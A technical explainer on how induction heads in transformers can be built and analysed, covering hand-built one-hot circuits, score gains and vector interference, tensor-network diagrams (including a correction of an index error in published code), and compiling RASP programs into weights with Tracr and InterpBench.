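In the input "start A A A B C", the final C has not occurred before, so every score in the second head is 0 and each of the six positions gets a sixth of the attention. The head then copies the average of the context. Half of that average is A, so A has a logit of 5 when $\gamma = 10$. The start token, B and C have 1.67 each, and D has 0. The output gain that makes correct predictions confident also amplifies this average, so the circuit predicts A with a probability of 90% even though it found no match.

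The repair is to send this attention to the start token, as the models of Elhage and colleagues do. That token gets a moderate score, above the scores of ordinary non-matching positions and below that of a real match, and its value becomes zero so that the head copies nothing from it. This takes one extra row in the query and key matrices:

$$W_Q^2 = \begin{pmatrix} \beta\, \Pi_{\text{tok}} \\ \sigma\, \mathbf{1}^\top \Pi_{\text{tok}} \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K^2 = \begin{pmatrix} \Pi_{\text{prev}} \\ s^\top \Pi_{\text{tok}} \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V^2 = (I - s s^\top)\, \Pi_{\text{tok}} .$$

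Here $s$ is the one-hot vector of the start token and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The entries of any one-hot vector add up to 1, so the new row of $W_Q^2$ outputs $\sigma$ for every current token. The new row of $W_K^2$ outputs 1 only at the start token. This row has to read the token block because position 1 also stores "start", as its *predecessor*. A key that read the previous-token block would also draw attention to the first real word.

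With $\sigma = 5$, the start token gets 97% of the attention in the example, and the probability of A falls from 90% to 23%, close to the 20% of a uniform guess. In the original example, "start A B C D A", the match still gets 99.3% of the attention at $\beta = 10$.

Both scores must grow with input length. At $n = 1000$, $\sigma$ must be about 11.5 to put 99% of the attention on the start token when nothing matches. A real match must outscore the start token as well as the other positions, so $\beta$ must be about 16.1 for the match to get 99%. The ability to abstain therefore adds about 4.6 to the required gain.

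### A gain that fails on longer inputs

On six tokens, $\beta = 5$ puts 97% of the attention on the match, which might seem enough if that is the only length tested. The following table shows the same circuit on longer inputs, without the extra score on the start token.

| Visible positions | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.6% | 96.7% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 60.0% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
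| 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.9% | 95.7% | 99.97% |
| 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.15% | 18.1% | 97.0% |

The match has the highest score in every cell. Each other position also gets a little attention, so the match's share falls as the number of positions grows. At 1,000 positions and $\beta = 5$, the match gets about 148 times as much attention as any other position, but together the others get 87% of the total.

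If those positions hold many different tokens, B still has the largest logit, but its logit shrinks in proportion to the attention it gets. If a common word fills a fifth of the context, that word gets about 17% of the attention and has a larger logit than B.

Choosing $\beta$ for the longest input the circuit has to handle fixes this, as does letting $\beta$ grow with $\ln n$. A larger $\beta$ has no drawback with exact one-hot vectors, because it multiplies a difference between exactly 1 and exactly 0, but with any other vectors it also multiplies errors.

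### Replacing one-hot vectors with random ones

One-hot vectors need too many dimensions for a real vocabulary. The layout above would need more than 150,000 dimensions for 50,000 tokens, compared with 768 in a small language model. A construction that matches on several tokens is even larger. The one in *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses $9(3+6S)^2 + (S+T)(3+6S)$ parameters for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens and inputs of length $T$, which is more than 800 billion for 50,000 tokens.

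Random vectors are the usual substitute. If the entries of two $d$-dimensional vectors are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, each vector has a length close to 1, and their dot product typically has a magnitude around $1/\sqrt{d}$. A high-dimensional space can hold far more than $d$ nearly orthogonal vectors.

The weight matrices are still sums of outer products, as in the one-hot circuit. The outer product $v u^\top$ maps a unit vector $u$ to $v$ and any vector orthogonal to $u$ to 0, so a sum of outer products works as a lookup table. For example, the second QK circuit in the one-hot construction, $\beta\,\Pi_{\text{tok}}^\top \Pi_{\text{prev}}$, is a sum of five outer products, each pairing a token with the same token stored as a predecessor.

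Bietti and colleagues write the whole induction circuit this way. Let $w_k$ be the embedding of token $k$, $p_t$ the vector of position $t$, and $u_k$ the direction that the unembedding reads for token $k$. With the gains written in, their construction is

$$W_Q^{1\top} W_K^1 = \beta_{\text{prev}} \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_Q^{2\top} W_K^2 = \beta \sum_k w_k\, (\Phi w_k)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \gamma \sum_k u_k\, (W_V^2 w_k)^\top .$$

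The matrix $\Phi = W_O^1 W_V^1$ is the first head's OV circuit. Its entries are random, and it replaces the previous-token block. Because $\Phi w_A$ is nearly orthogonal to $w_A$, the circuit can distinguish "A is the token here" from "A is the token before" even when both vectors occupy the same dimensions. If the second sum runs over only some of the tokens, the head does induction on only those tokens.

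This kind of table is linear, so if it turns $u_i$ into $v_i$ and $u_j$ into $v_j$, it must turn $u_i + u_j$ into $v_i + v_j$. Bietti and colleagues note that giving the pair a different output requires something nonlinear, such as an MLP.

#### How much the vectors interfere

After the first layer, the vector at each position is a sum of four parts: its own token, its own position, and the copied token and position of its predecessor. The first head copies both the token and the position because $\Phi$ does not filter. Each score in the second head is a sum of 16 products, one for each pairing of a part at the query with a part at the key. The circuit needs only one of these products, and the other 15 would be 0 if the vectors were exactly orthogonal.

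Bietti and colleagues assume that $d$ is large enough and do not work out the resulting error. A rough estimate treats the unwanted products as independent errors of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, where a match has size 1. Sixteen of them add up to a typical error of $4/\sqrt{d}$, and the largest of 999 such errors is about 3.2 times the typical one.

| Dimension | Typical overlap of two vectors | Typical error in a score | Best wrong score out of 999 |
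|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 768 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

Once the last column reaches 1, some wrong position typically scores as high as the real match. Raising the gain then makes things worse by concentrating attention on the wrong position.

Interference also matters well before that point. If a score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the attention to wrong positions grows by a factor of $e^{\beta^2\varepsilon^2/2}$ on average. The gain of 11.5, which gave 99% attention at 1,000 positions with one-hot vectors, gives about 96% at 768 dimensions and about 60% at 256. Both figures use the favorable assumption that the match's own score has no error.

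The best remedy is to reduce the number of unwanted products. If the query matrix reads only the current token and the key matrix reads only the copied predecessor, one product out of 16 remains, and the typical error falls from $4/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is the same block layout as before, but with random vectors instead of one-hot vectors inside each block. Training can have a similar effect. Bietti and colleagues report that learned matrices often respond to one part of the sum and filter out the rest as noise.

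### What a head's rank allows

In the example, the second head's queries have five dimensions, one per token. An exact table for 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 dimensions, because the matrix that has a 1 for each token paired with itself and a 0 for every other pair has full rank. A head with 64 dimensions has QK and OV circuits of rank 64 at most, so it cannot carry out the literal induction rule for every A and B with exact scores.

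The head only needs the right token to score higher than the others, so the scores don't have to be exact and a low-rank matrix is enough. For example, if 50,000 token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, which takes just two dimensions, each vector has its largest dot product with itself, and the right token always ranks first. But its neighbours on the circle score lower by only about 8 parts in a billion, so the gain would have to be over a billion to separate them. Rank therefore determines how much gain the head needs and how much error it can tolerate.

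If the matrices read clean blocks and then compress them to 64 random dimensions, the typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, however wide the residual stream is. Allowing for this error raises the required scaling only modestly. Reaching 99% attention at 1,000 positions takes a gain of about 12.8 instead of 11.5, and reaching 99% output probability in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes $\gamma \approx 17.9$ instead of 15.4.

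Copying is harder than matching because the head has to distinguish B from the entire vocabulary, but A only from the other tokens in the context. In this estimate, the highest-scoring wrong position gets about 0.4 of the correct position's score, while the highest-scoring wrong token gets about 0.5 of B's logit. A builder with few dimensions to spare should therefore give them to the OV circuit first. A coarse QK circuit can even be useful, because it lets the head match tokens that are similar but not identical.

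The estimate is also optimistic because it uses random vectors. In trained models, words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a low-rank head confuses them more often than unrelated ones. Unlike the one-hot circuit, a rank-limited circuit should therefore raise the logits of tokens whose embeddings are close to B's along with the logit of B itself, and it should do induction better on some tokens than on others.

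Several induction heads can contribute to the same prediction. If each compresses the tokens to a different set of 64 random dimensions, the correct logits add up in full while the errors partly cancel. Four heads halve the relative error, from 0.125 to about 0.06, and twelve reduce it to 0.036, the same as for uncompressed vectors with 768 dimensions. Ablating one of the twelve would barely change the prediction, even though each runs the same algorithm.

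## Writing the circuit as a tensor network

Almost every matrix in the one-hot circuit reads a block of the residual stream or writes to one, and the main exception shifts positions by one. This is hard to see in a list of eight matrices, because the reader has to track which output feeds which input. Tensor-network notation draws those connections as lines. Roger Penrose introduced it in 1971, and physicists use it for quantum systems. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) applies it to transformers and uses it to derive an induction circuit.

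### Shapes with legs

A tensor here is an array of numbers. In a diagram, it is a shape with one leg for each index, so a vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means multiplying the entries and summing over the index the legs now share. For example, joining the legs of two vectors $a$ and $b$ gives their dot product, $\sum_i a_i b_i$. Any legs left free are the indices of the result. An identity matrix is drawn as a plain line because multiplying by it leaves a tensor unchanged.

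Let $X$ be the matrix with one row per position, holding that position's residual stream. A head's attention scores are then a chain:

```
q ── X ── W_Q ── W_K ── X ── k
```

The middle line runs over the dimensions of the head, and the lines on either side of it run over the dimensions of the residual stream. The free legs are q and k, so the result has one score for each pair of positions. One can do the sums in any order, and doing the sum over the head dimensions first gives the QK circuit.

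In code, the same chain is one call to `einsum`, a function in PyTorch and similar libraries that takes a name for every leg:

```
einsum('q d, h d, h e, k e -> q k', X, W_Q, W_K, X)
```

A name that appears twice before the arrow but not after it labels a joined leg, and the names after the arrow label the free legs.

The notation comes from a field in which everything is linear, and it has no symbol for softmax. Taylor adds bubbles to represent nonlinear functions. The reader first calculates everything inside a bubble, then applies the function to the result. The bubbles therefore fix part of the order of calculation, and the reader cannot merge matrices across a bubble's edge.

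### Frozen attention and the path expansion

Freezing the attention weights $A$ at their recorded values removes the bubble around softmax. A head then adds $A X (W_O W_V)^\top$ to the residual stream. In the diagram, $A$ connects to the position leg of $X$ and $W_O W_V$ connects to the embedding leg. No other tensor in the model acts on the position leg, so only attention moves information between positions.

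Freezing makes it possible to split the output of a two-layer attention-only transformer into separate routes. Write $x$ for the embeddings and $h$ for what the first layer adds. The second layer reads $x + h$ three times, for its queries, its keys and its values. Taking either $x$ or $h$ each time gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ terms. Two more routes skip the second layer, because both $x$ and $h$ also go straight to the unembedding. That makes ten:

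| Terms | Number | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| No composition | 3 | embeddings straight to the output; first layer alone; second layer reading only $x$ |
| Single composition | 3 | second layer reads $h$ for its queries, its keys or its values |
| Higher-order | 4 | second layer reads $h$ for two of them (three ways) or for all three |

The induction circuit is the single K-composition term.

This sum is only approximate, as Taylor points out, because softmax does not act separately on each term. Before softmax, the split is exact. With $W = W_Q^{2\top} W_K^2$, a score in the second layer is

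$$S(q,k) = x_q^\top W x_k + h_q^\top W x_k + x_q^\top W h_k + h_q^\top W h_k .$$

Softmax exponentiates this total, so contributions that add in the score multiply in the attention weight. Suppose two of the four terms each add 3 more to one position's score than to the scores of nine others. Either term alone would put 69% of the attention on that position, and together they put 98% there.

Taylor defends the expansion by saying that these nonlinearities are "pretty linear". That is hard to accept for an induction circuit, which works only because its gain pushes softmax to an extreme. A two-step version avoids the problem. The first step splits the scores into the four terms above and computes the attention weights from their sum. The second step holds those weights fixed and splits the output into four terms that add up exactly: the embeddings, the first layer, the second layer, and V-composition.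 In the V-composition term, the two attention patterns multiply to $A^2A^1$, and the two OV circuits also multiply.

The number of terms also grows fast. Counting each head separately, a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 26,377 terms instead of ten. Even without separating heads, a third layer would raise the count from ten to 1,010. The expansion is therefore useful only if a few terms account for most of the model's output. Taylor hopes they do because each head uses only a small part of the residual stream, so different heads can use separate parts. But 12 heads of 64 dimensions fill all 768, so some heads in neighbouring layers have to interact, and Taylor recommends checking the assumption on each model.

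Counting connections instead of complete routes keeps the list short. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* does this for a two-layer model with MLPs. Each component reads from everything before it, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 connections, or 23 if queries and keys count as separate components.

### Deriving the toy induction head

Taylor starts from the K-composition term. Written out, the score that the second head computes through it is

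$$S(q,k) = \sum_j x_q^\top\, \underbrace{W_Q^{2\top} W_K^2\, W_O^1 W_V^1}_{\text{Match}}\, x_j\, A^1(k,j).$$

Here $j$ is a position from which the first head copied something to $k$.

Four weight matrices stand between the tokens $x_q$ and $x_j$, so they act as a single matrix, which Taylor calls Match. Match should give a high score when the tokens are the same and a score near zero otherwise. The identity matrix does this if different tokens have nearly orthogonal vectors. In the one-hot circuit, multiplying the four matrices gives $\beta\,\Pi_{\text{tok}}^\top \Pi_{\text{tok}}$, which is the identity on the token block times the score gain.

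With Match in place, a query from the second "brown" in the fox example picks out $j$ = the first "brown". But the head needs the position after it. The first head's attention pattern supplies the shift if

$$A^1(k,j) = 1 \text{ when } j = k-1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

which is a previous-token head. Only one term of the sum survives, and the score becomes

$$S(q,k) = x_q \cdot x_{k-1}.$$

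The second "brown" also matches itself, but this is harmless because the shift would send the match to the next position, which does not exist yet.

The second head now attends to "fox". It remains for $W_O^2 W_V^2$ and the unembedding to pass "fox" through to the output, so that $W_U W_O^2 W_V^2\, x_k$ is largest for the token at position $k$. These matrices can also act as identities on the relevant dimensions. Since identities are plain lines, very little is left of the scoring part of the diagram:

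```
q ── X ── X ── shift ── k
```

### Suppressing the other paths

The derivation covers one of ten terms. The other nine are still in the model, so the weights have to keep them small. Taylor states this requirement without working through a case, but the fox example shows how important it is.

Suppose that the first head copies the previous token into the same dimensions that hold the current one, and that the second head's QK circuit is the identity. If the token vectors are orthogonal and have length one, the four parts of the score at the second "brown" are:

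| Part of the score | first "quick" | first "brown" | "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no composition, $x_q \cdot x_k$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q-composition, $x_{q-1} \cdot x_k$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K-composition, $x_q \cdot x_{k-1}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q- and K-composition, $x_{q-1} \cdot x_{k-1}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| total | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The circuit fails even though its induction term is exactly right. The first "brown" gets the most attention because it is the same word as the current one and has the same predecessor, so the head copies "brown".

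The one-hot circuit solves this with separate blocks, which make every part except K-composition zero. For the direct path from the embeddings to the output, Taylor notes that something probably has to subtract the original "brown" from the residual stream. In the one-hot circuit, the unembedding instead has zero weights on the token block.

### The numerical check

Taylor tests the toy head with a short program. It draws six random vectors of 768 entries each, puts three copies of the set in a row to make a sequence of 18, and computes the attention pattern with Match set to the identity. The plot shows the expected stripes. Positions in the second and third copies attend five places back, and those in the third copy also attend eleven places back.

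The vectors' entries are uniform between 0 and 1. The square of such an entry averages 1/3, so a vector's dot product with itself is about $768/3 = 256$. The product of two independent entries averages 1/4, so different vectors score about $768/4 = 192$. This is far from the "near zero" that Match is supposed to give, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The gap of 64 makes the matching position's attention weight about $6 \times 10^{27}$ times that of each non-matching position, so it gets essentially all the attention.

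That test is very favourable because the program leaves out the usual division by the square root of the head's dimension. With Match as a full identity, the dimension is 768, so dividing by its square root, 27.7, would shrink the gap to about 2.3. A match would then get only ten times as much attention as any other position. At position 10 (counting from 0), where one of the ten visible positions matches, the match would get about 53% of the attention.

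A head with 64 dimensions could not have this Match matrix, because the head's matrix can have rank at most 64 and the identity on 768 dimensions has rank 768. If Match kept only 64 of the coordinates, the gap would be about 5.3 before scaling and 0.67 after. The sharp stripes in the plot therefore come partly from the size of the vectors. A builder using realistic dimensions would have to scale up the scores to make up the difference.

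Softmax also saturates at positions where nothing matches. The non-matching scores in a row typically differ by several points, so most of the attention goes to the position with the largest score. The toy model has no start token to receive that attention instead.

The check computes only the attention pattern of the K-composition term. It confirms that the chosen tensors produce an induction pattern when nothing interferes. It doesn't use a trained model, and it omits competing paths, the second layer's OV circuit and token predictions.

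### An index error that periodic input hides

Read literally, the published code does not compute $x_q \cdot x_{k-1}$. Let $P$ be the shift matrix in the program, which has a 1 wherever the column number is one less than the row number. With shorter names for the legs, the contraction is

```
einsum('i d, d e, j e, j m -> m i', X, Match, X, P)
```

$P$ links row $j$ to column $m = j - 1$, so the entry in row $m$ and column $i$ is $x_{m+1} \cdot x_i$. The program then masks the upper right of the matrix, including the diagonal, and applies softmax along each row. Rows are therefore queries and columns are keys, and the score is

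$$S(q,k) = x_{q+1} \cdot x_k .$$

Three tokens $a$, $b$, $c$ are enough to show the difference. Before masking, the published contraction and the intended one give

$$S_{\text{published}} = \begin{pmatrix} b\cdot a & b\cdot b & b\cdot c\\ c\cdot a & c\cdot b & c\cdot c\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{intended}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a\cdot a & a\cdot b\\ 0 & b\cdot a & b\cdot b\\ 0 & c\cdot a & c\cdot b \end{pmatrix}.$$

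In the second row, the current token is $b$, but the published version compares the earlier tokens with $c$, the next token, which a language model is supposed to predict. The causal mask does not prevent this, because it hides later *keys* and $c$ enters through the *query*.

The formula in the text has the same mistake. It gives the first head's pattern as $A_{k,q} = \delta_{k,q+1}$, where $\delta$ is 1 if its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise. This puts the key one position after the query, but Taylor describes a head that attends to the previous token. Both published versions of the code contain the same contraction, so a typesetting error is unlikely.

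The plot looks right because the input is periodic. In a repeated block, the earlier copy of the *next* token is also the token after the earlier copy of the *current* one, so both formulas pick the same position. They part ways only at the edges of the blocks. With 18 tokens numbered from 0, the rows that differ in their matches are the last ones of the three copies:

| Row | Published: attends to | Intended: attends to |
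|---|---|---|
| 5 | position 0 | no match |
| 11 | positions 0 and 6, half each | position 6 |
| 17 | all 17 earlier positions equally | positions 6 and 12, half each |

Row 5 shows the error. It is the end of the first copy, so a causal circuit cannot detect that a repetition is about to start, yet the published version already attends to the beginning of the block. Row 17 fails because there is no next token. Both failures are easy to dismiss as edge effects in a plot with 18 rows.

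The corrected contraction swaps the legs of the shift matrix and the legs of the output:

```
einsum('i d, d e, j e, m j -> i m', X, Match, X, P)
```

The two swaps together leave the stripes in the correct places. With only one swap, every position would match the position just before it, and the extra stripe next to the diagonal would have exposed the mistake.

An input that does not repeat exactly separates the two versions. In A B C A D, the second A follows the induction rule if it attends to B:

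| Position | Token | Published | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | attends to the first A | no match |
| 3 | A | no match | attends to B |
| 4 | D | all scores zero | no match |

The published version misses the only case of induction in the sequence. At C it finds the first A, because the next token is also an A. A test on repeated sequences therefore needs at least one input where the continuation changes.

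The mistake does not affect the construction, since the corrected code produces the same stripes. But it shows a limit of the notation. Every leg involved has length 18, so the wrong contraction is a valid diagram of a different circuit, and PyTorch reports no error.

### Proving and designing with diagrams

A stricter version of the notation could catch some errors of this kind. *Graphical einops* (Wang-Maścianica and Khatri, 2026) gives rules for rewriting diagrams so that a diagram can serve as a proof. For operations that only rearrange, copy, drop or pad entries, it also gives a procedure that decides whether two diagrams are equal. The procedure reduces each diagram to a function that maps every output entry to the input entry it comes from. "Read the next position" and "read the previous position" are different functions, so the procedure would distinguish them, but someone would still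 have to specify which one the circuit needs. The guarantee does not cover softmax or sums, so it does not extend to a whole attention head.

They also treat attention masks as a way of selecting inputs, so masked attention is ordinary attention in which each query has its own list of visible keys and values. The causal mask is then part of the diagram's structure, whereas Taylor's program implements it by subtracting a large number from the forbidden scores.

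Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, uses the notation to design models whose inner steps people can read, such as concept bottlenecks, which predict named concepts first and compute the answer from those. The largest example is Steerling-8B, a language model whose main operations fit into about 30 lines of code. Barbiero credits Taylor with using the notation to reverse-engineer trained components such as induction heads, but Taylor built the induction head by hand and checked it numerically with random vectors. Barbiero also reports that the diagrams are exact for sums of products but need ad hoc additions for masks, nonlinear functions and choosing the largest few entries, which is the same weakness that Taylor's bubbles address.

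### TensorLens

Trained models also contain MLPs and layer normalisation, which *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) freezes along with attention. It fixes the factor by which layer normalisation rescales each position, and replaces each activation function $\phi(z)$ in the MLPs with multiplication by the value of $\phi(z)/z$ on the given input. Every layer is then linear, and multiplying the layers together gives one tensor with four legs: input position, input dimension, output position and output dimension. Apart from biases, the contributions of the input tokens add up exactly to the model's logit on that input.

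For 128 tokens and 768 dimensions, this tensor has about 9.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues therefore also collapse it to one number per pair of positions, which gives a map that looks like an attention pattern but covers the whole model. To test the map, they masked the input tokens it ranked most important and measured how much the model's final representation changed. In the image model DeiT-Base, their best version scored above 0.82 (higher is better), and all methods based on combining attention matrices scored below 0.6. In the text model BERT-Base, the figures were above 0.158 and below 0.09. The models in which induction circuits matter are those that predict the next token, such as Pythia-1B. In these models, the method came first or second, but by less convincing margins.

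In a second experiment, Atad and colleagues tested whether the tensor carries over to new inputs. They averaged the tensors of three examples of a relation, such as the one between a job and its workplace, and applied the average to other examples. On most relations, the averaged tensor reproduced Pythia-1B's answers more often than an earlier linear method did. On some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to random guessing.

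They also prove a weak bound on the error when the input changes slightly. The bound allows an error as large as the entire change in the model's output plus a further term, so it does not guarantee that the tensor follows the change at all.

Freezing attention hides the K-composition in an induction circuit, just as a plot of the attention pattern does. In the one-hot circuit, a tensor computed on the fox text attributes none of the prediction to the first "brown". If we change that "brown" to "red", the frozen tensor still predicts "fox", but the circuit itself no longer finds a match.

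## Compiling a circuit from a program

Taylor's index error went unnoticed because a diagram with the wrong shift is still a valid diagram. Another way to build a circuit is to write the algorithm as a short program, test it on a few inputs, and compile it into weights.

### Induction as a program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a language for this called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on). It builds new sequences of the same length with three kinds of operation:

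- An elementwise operation, such as `indices + 1`, changes each position on its own. It corresponds to an MLP.
- `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition. It returns a matrix of true and false entries with one row per query and one column per key, which corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes such a matrix and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row, as a head does with its values.

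Induction takes four lines, in which `k` and `q` stand for a key and a query:

```
prev   = select(indices, indices, k == q - 1)
before = aggregate(prev, tokens)
match  = select(before, tokens, k == q)
next   = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

On the input "A B C D A", `before` is empty at the first position and holds A, B, C, D at the next four, so the last entry of `next` is B.

By default, RASP lets every position see the whole input. Without a causal mask, the program outputs "B C D A B", which looks like perfect prediction only because the program looks up the next token at the first four positions. With the mask, the program makes a prediction only at the final A. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a variant called RASP-L, in which `select` looks only backwards unless the programmer changes the setting.

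Two earlier occurrences of A with different successors are again a problem. RASP-L represents tokens as whole numbers and can take the mean or the maximum of the selected values. If the successors are B, numbered 2, and D, numbered 4, their mean is 3, which is C, a token that never followed A. The maximum is D, but only because D has the higher number. The program can get the most recent successor by taking the maximum of the matching *positions* instead and using one more head to fetch the token there.

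A program also shows how large a transformer it needs. Each `aggregate` is a head and must come after the heads it depends on, so induction needs two layers. Weiss and colleagues tested such counts by training transformers of the predicted sizes. Their program for reversing a string needs two layers, and trained models averaged 99.9% accuracy with two layers but 23.1% with one. For sorting, removing a layer only lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 99.0%, apparently because the alphabet was small enough for the models to count each letter instead. A program's layer count is therefore an upper bound on what the task requires.

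### From the program to weights

Weiss and colleagues did not produce the weights themselves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and computes which values each variable can take, which requires a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. It then gives each variable its own block of the residual stream, with one dimension for each possible value, or a single dimension if the programmer marks the variable as numerical.

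Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which for one-hot variables works as a lookup table. A `select` becomes a QK circuit with a 1 for every pair of query and key values that meets the condition. For `k == q - 1`, the QK matrix is the shift matrix $M$ of the hand-built circuit, and for `k == q` it is the identity. The `aggregate` becomes the OV circuit, which copies from the block that holds the values to the block that holds the result. Finally, Tracr places each operation in a layer after everything it depends on, and splits the QK and OV circuits into the query, key, value and output matrices.

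For induction, this gives the same four blocks as in the hand-built circuit, plus a few extra dimensions, such as one that always holds 1. Each Tracr layer contains attention and an MLP, but the induction circuit doesn't use the MLPs.

The wording of the program affects which layer each head ends up in, though. If the first line were `select(indices, indices - 1, k == q)`, the subtraction would need an MLP, so the first attention layer would do nothing, the previous-token head would move to the second layer, and the induction head would move to the third.

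Tracr also uses a large score gain, multiplying all scores by 100, so a match scores 100, the start token 50 and everything else 0. When nothing matches, the start token gets at least 99% of the attention for inputs of up to about $5 \times 10^{19}$ tokens.

### What the compiler guarantees and what it costs

Apart from small numerical errors, the compiled model computes what the program computes on every input within the chosen vocabulary and length. Each dimension of its residual stream has a label. To get these properties, the builder has to accept several restrictions.

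Tracr supports one-hot values only in heads that never attend to more than one token. The induction program meets this condition only where the current token has at most one earlier occurrence, as in the second copy of a block of distinct tokens. In a third copy, each token has two earlier matches, but both have the same successor, so averaging their values still gives that successor.

A condition can also compare only one key variable with one query variable, so it can't match on two tokens directly. The builder could first combine each pair of neighbouring tokens into a single variable, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that variable would need 2.5 billion dimensions. Lindner and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer dimensions, though their compiler does not include it. The method adds the two score tables and gives the start token a score of 1.5 before scaling. A full match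 scores 2, so it gets the attention, while a partial match scores only 1, so attention goes to the start token instead. They also prove that no such method works in general for "or".

For comparisons with trained models, RASP's most important restriction is that it maps an input to a definite output. It cannot express that a head makes a token somewhat more probable, so a compiled induction circuit is not useful for predicting how strongly a trained model should favour B.

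The weights also differ from trained ones in that most are zero, and every variable keeps its own dimensions through all layers, even in layers that don't use it. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream. For a program that computes the fraction of x's so far in the input, this reduced the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy.

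A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the outputs of its layers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, even though the training penalised such differences. The compressed model seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot vector. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the model computed its output.

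### Training a model to keep the compiled circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains a new model from scratch and forces it to keep the circuit. The paper pairs each head and MLP of the compiled model with one in the same layer of the new model. The new model has up to four heads per layer, while Tracr's output usually has one or two, so some of the new model's heads have no counterpart.

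Both models run on a base input, but one component's output in each is replaced with its output on another input, the source. The new model is trained to give the same answer as the compiled one after this swap.

In the induction program, for example, suppose the base is "A B C D A", the source is "B D A C A", and the previous-token head's output on the base is replaced with its output on the source. Without the swap, the program outputs B for the base and C for the source. After the swap, the fourth position stores A as its predecessor, because A is third in the source. The induction head therefore attends to the fourth position and copies its token, which is still D from the base. A model passes only if it outputs D, so one that finds B by another method will fail.

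Even with these swaps, a spare head could compute part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the outputs of spare components and penalise any change in the answer. They trained their 16 main models until both conditions held on all validation inputs. When they left out the second condition, spare components affected the output.

The full collection has 86 models, 85 of them from compiled programs. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model.

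Such models are useful for testing methods that search a network for the circuit behind a behaviour, because their correct circuits are known. The correct circuits in ordinary models are unknown, and Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to get provably correct ones for real-world transformers. In InterpBench, one can count how many of the connections a method picks are correct.

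Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. ACDC was statistically tied with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, but edge attribution patching without integrated gradients did poorly.

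This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained their models. They found that the models had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfect scores, and small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

Another weakness of the answer key is that setting the output of a component outside the circuit to zero sometimes changed the model's answer. The training only requires that the answer stay the same when that output is replaced with the component's output on another input, so the component can still add a constant that the rest of the model relies on. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

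The training doesn't always succeed, either. Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 further programs, and only 8 of the resulting models passed their check. When it works, it can produce many models. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used it to make 100 variants of each of six programs for the same task.

### Compiling into a pretrained language model

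All of these models are small and do only one task. In the November 2026 preprint *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah instead writes circuits directly into two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The main circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, though they multiply only when the product is small enough. Other circuits evaluate logical expressions. Sah computes the weights from formulas, without gradients or training examples.

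The circuit gets new dimensions beside the model's original 2,560, and no weights connect the two sets. Several features of modern models break the assumptions of Tracr:

- **Normalisation.** Tracr leaves it out. In these models, it multiplies each position's vector by an unknown factor that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah's circuit carries a reference value of 1 beside each number. Both get the same factor, so their ratio is unaffected.
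- **MLPs without biases.** With no constant to compare against, a single such layer cannot implement a threshold that works at every scale. Sah proves this and uses two layers.
- **Rotary positions.** There is no position block to read, so a head has to find a fixed distance from a sum of cosines. With positive weights only, wrong distances still reach at least 0.61 of the full score. Allowing negative weights brings every wrong distance up to 1,024 tokens below −0.35.
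- **Layers without attention.** In Qwen, 24 of the 32 layers use a recurrent mechanism instead. Sah switches off its memory and uses its short convolution to move information one to three positions at a time.

Sah does not compile induction. The rotary construction could serve as a previous-token head but not as an induction head, because its keys depend on a token's position and whether it is active, not on which token it is.

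| Before → after | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with the right number (1,200 problems) | 15.7% → 97.1% | 47.3% → 99.5% |
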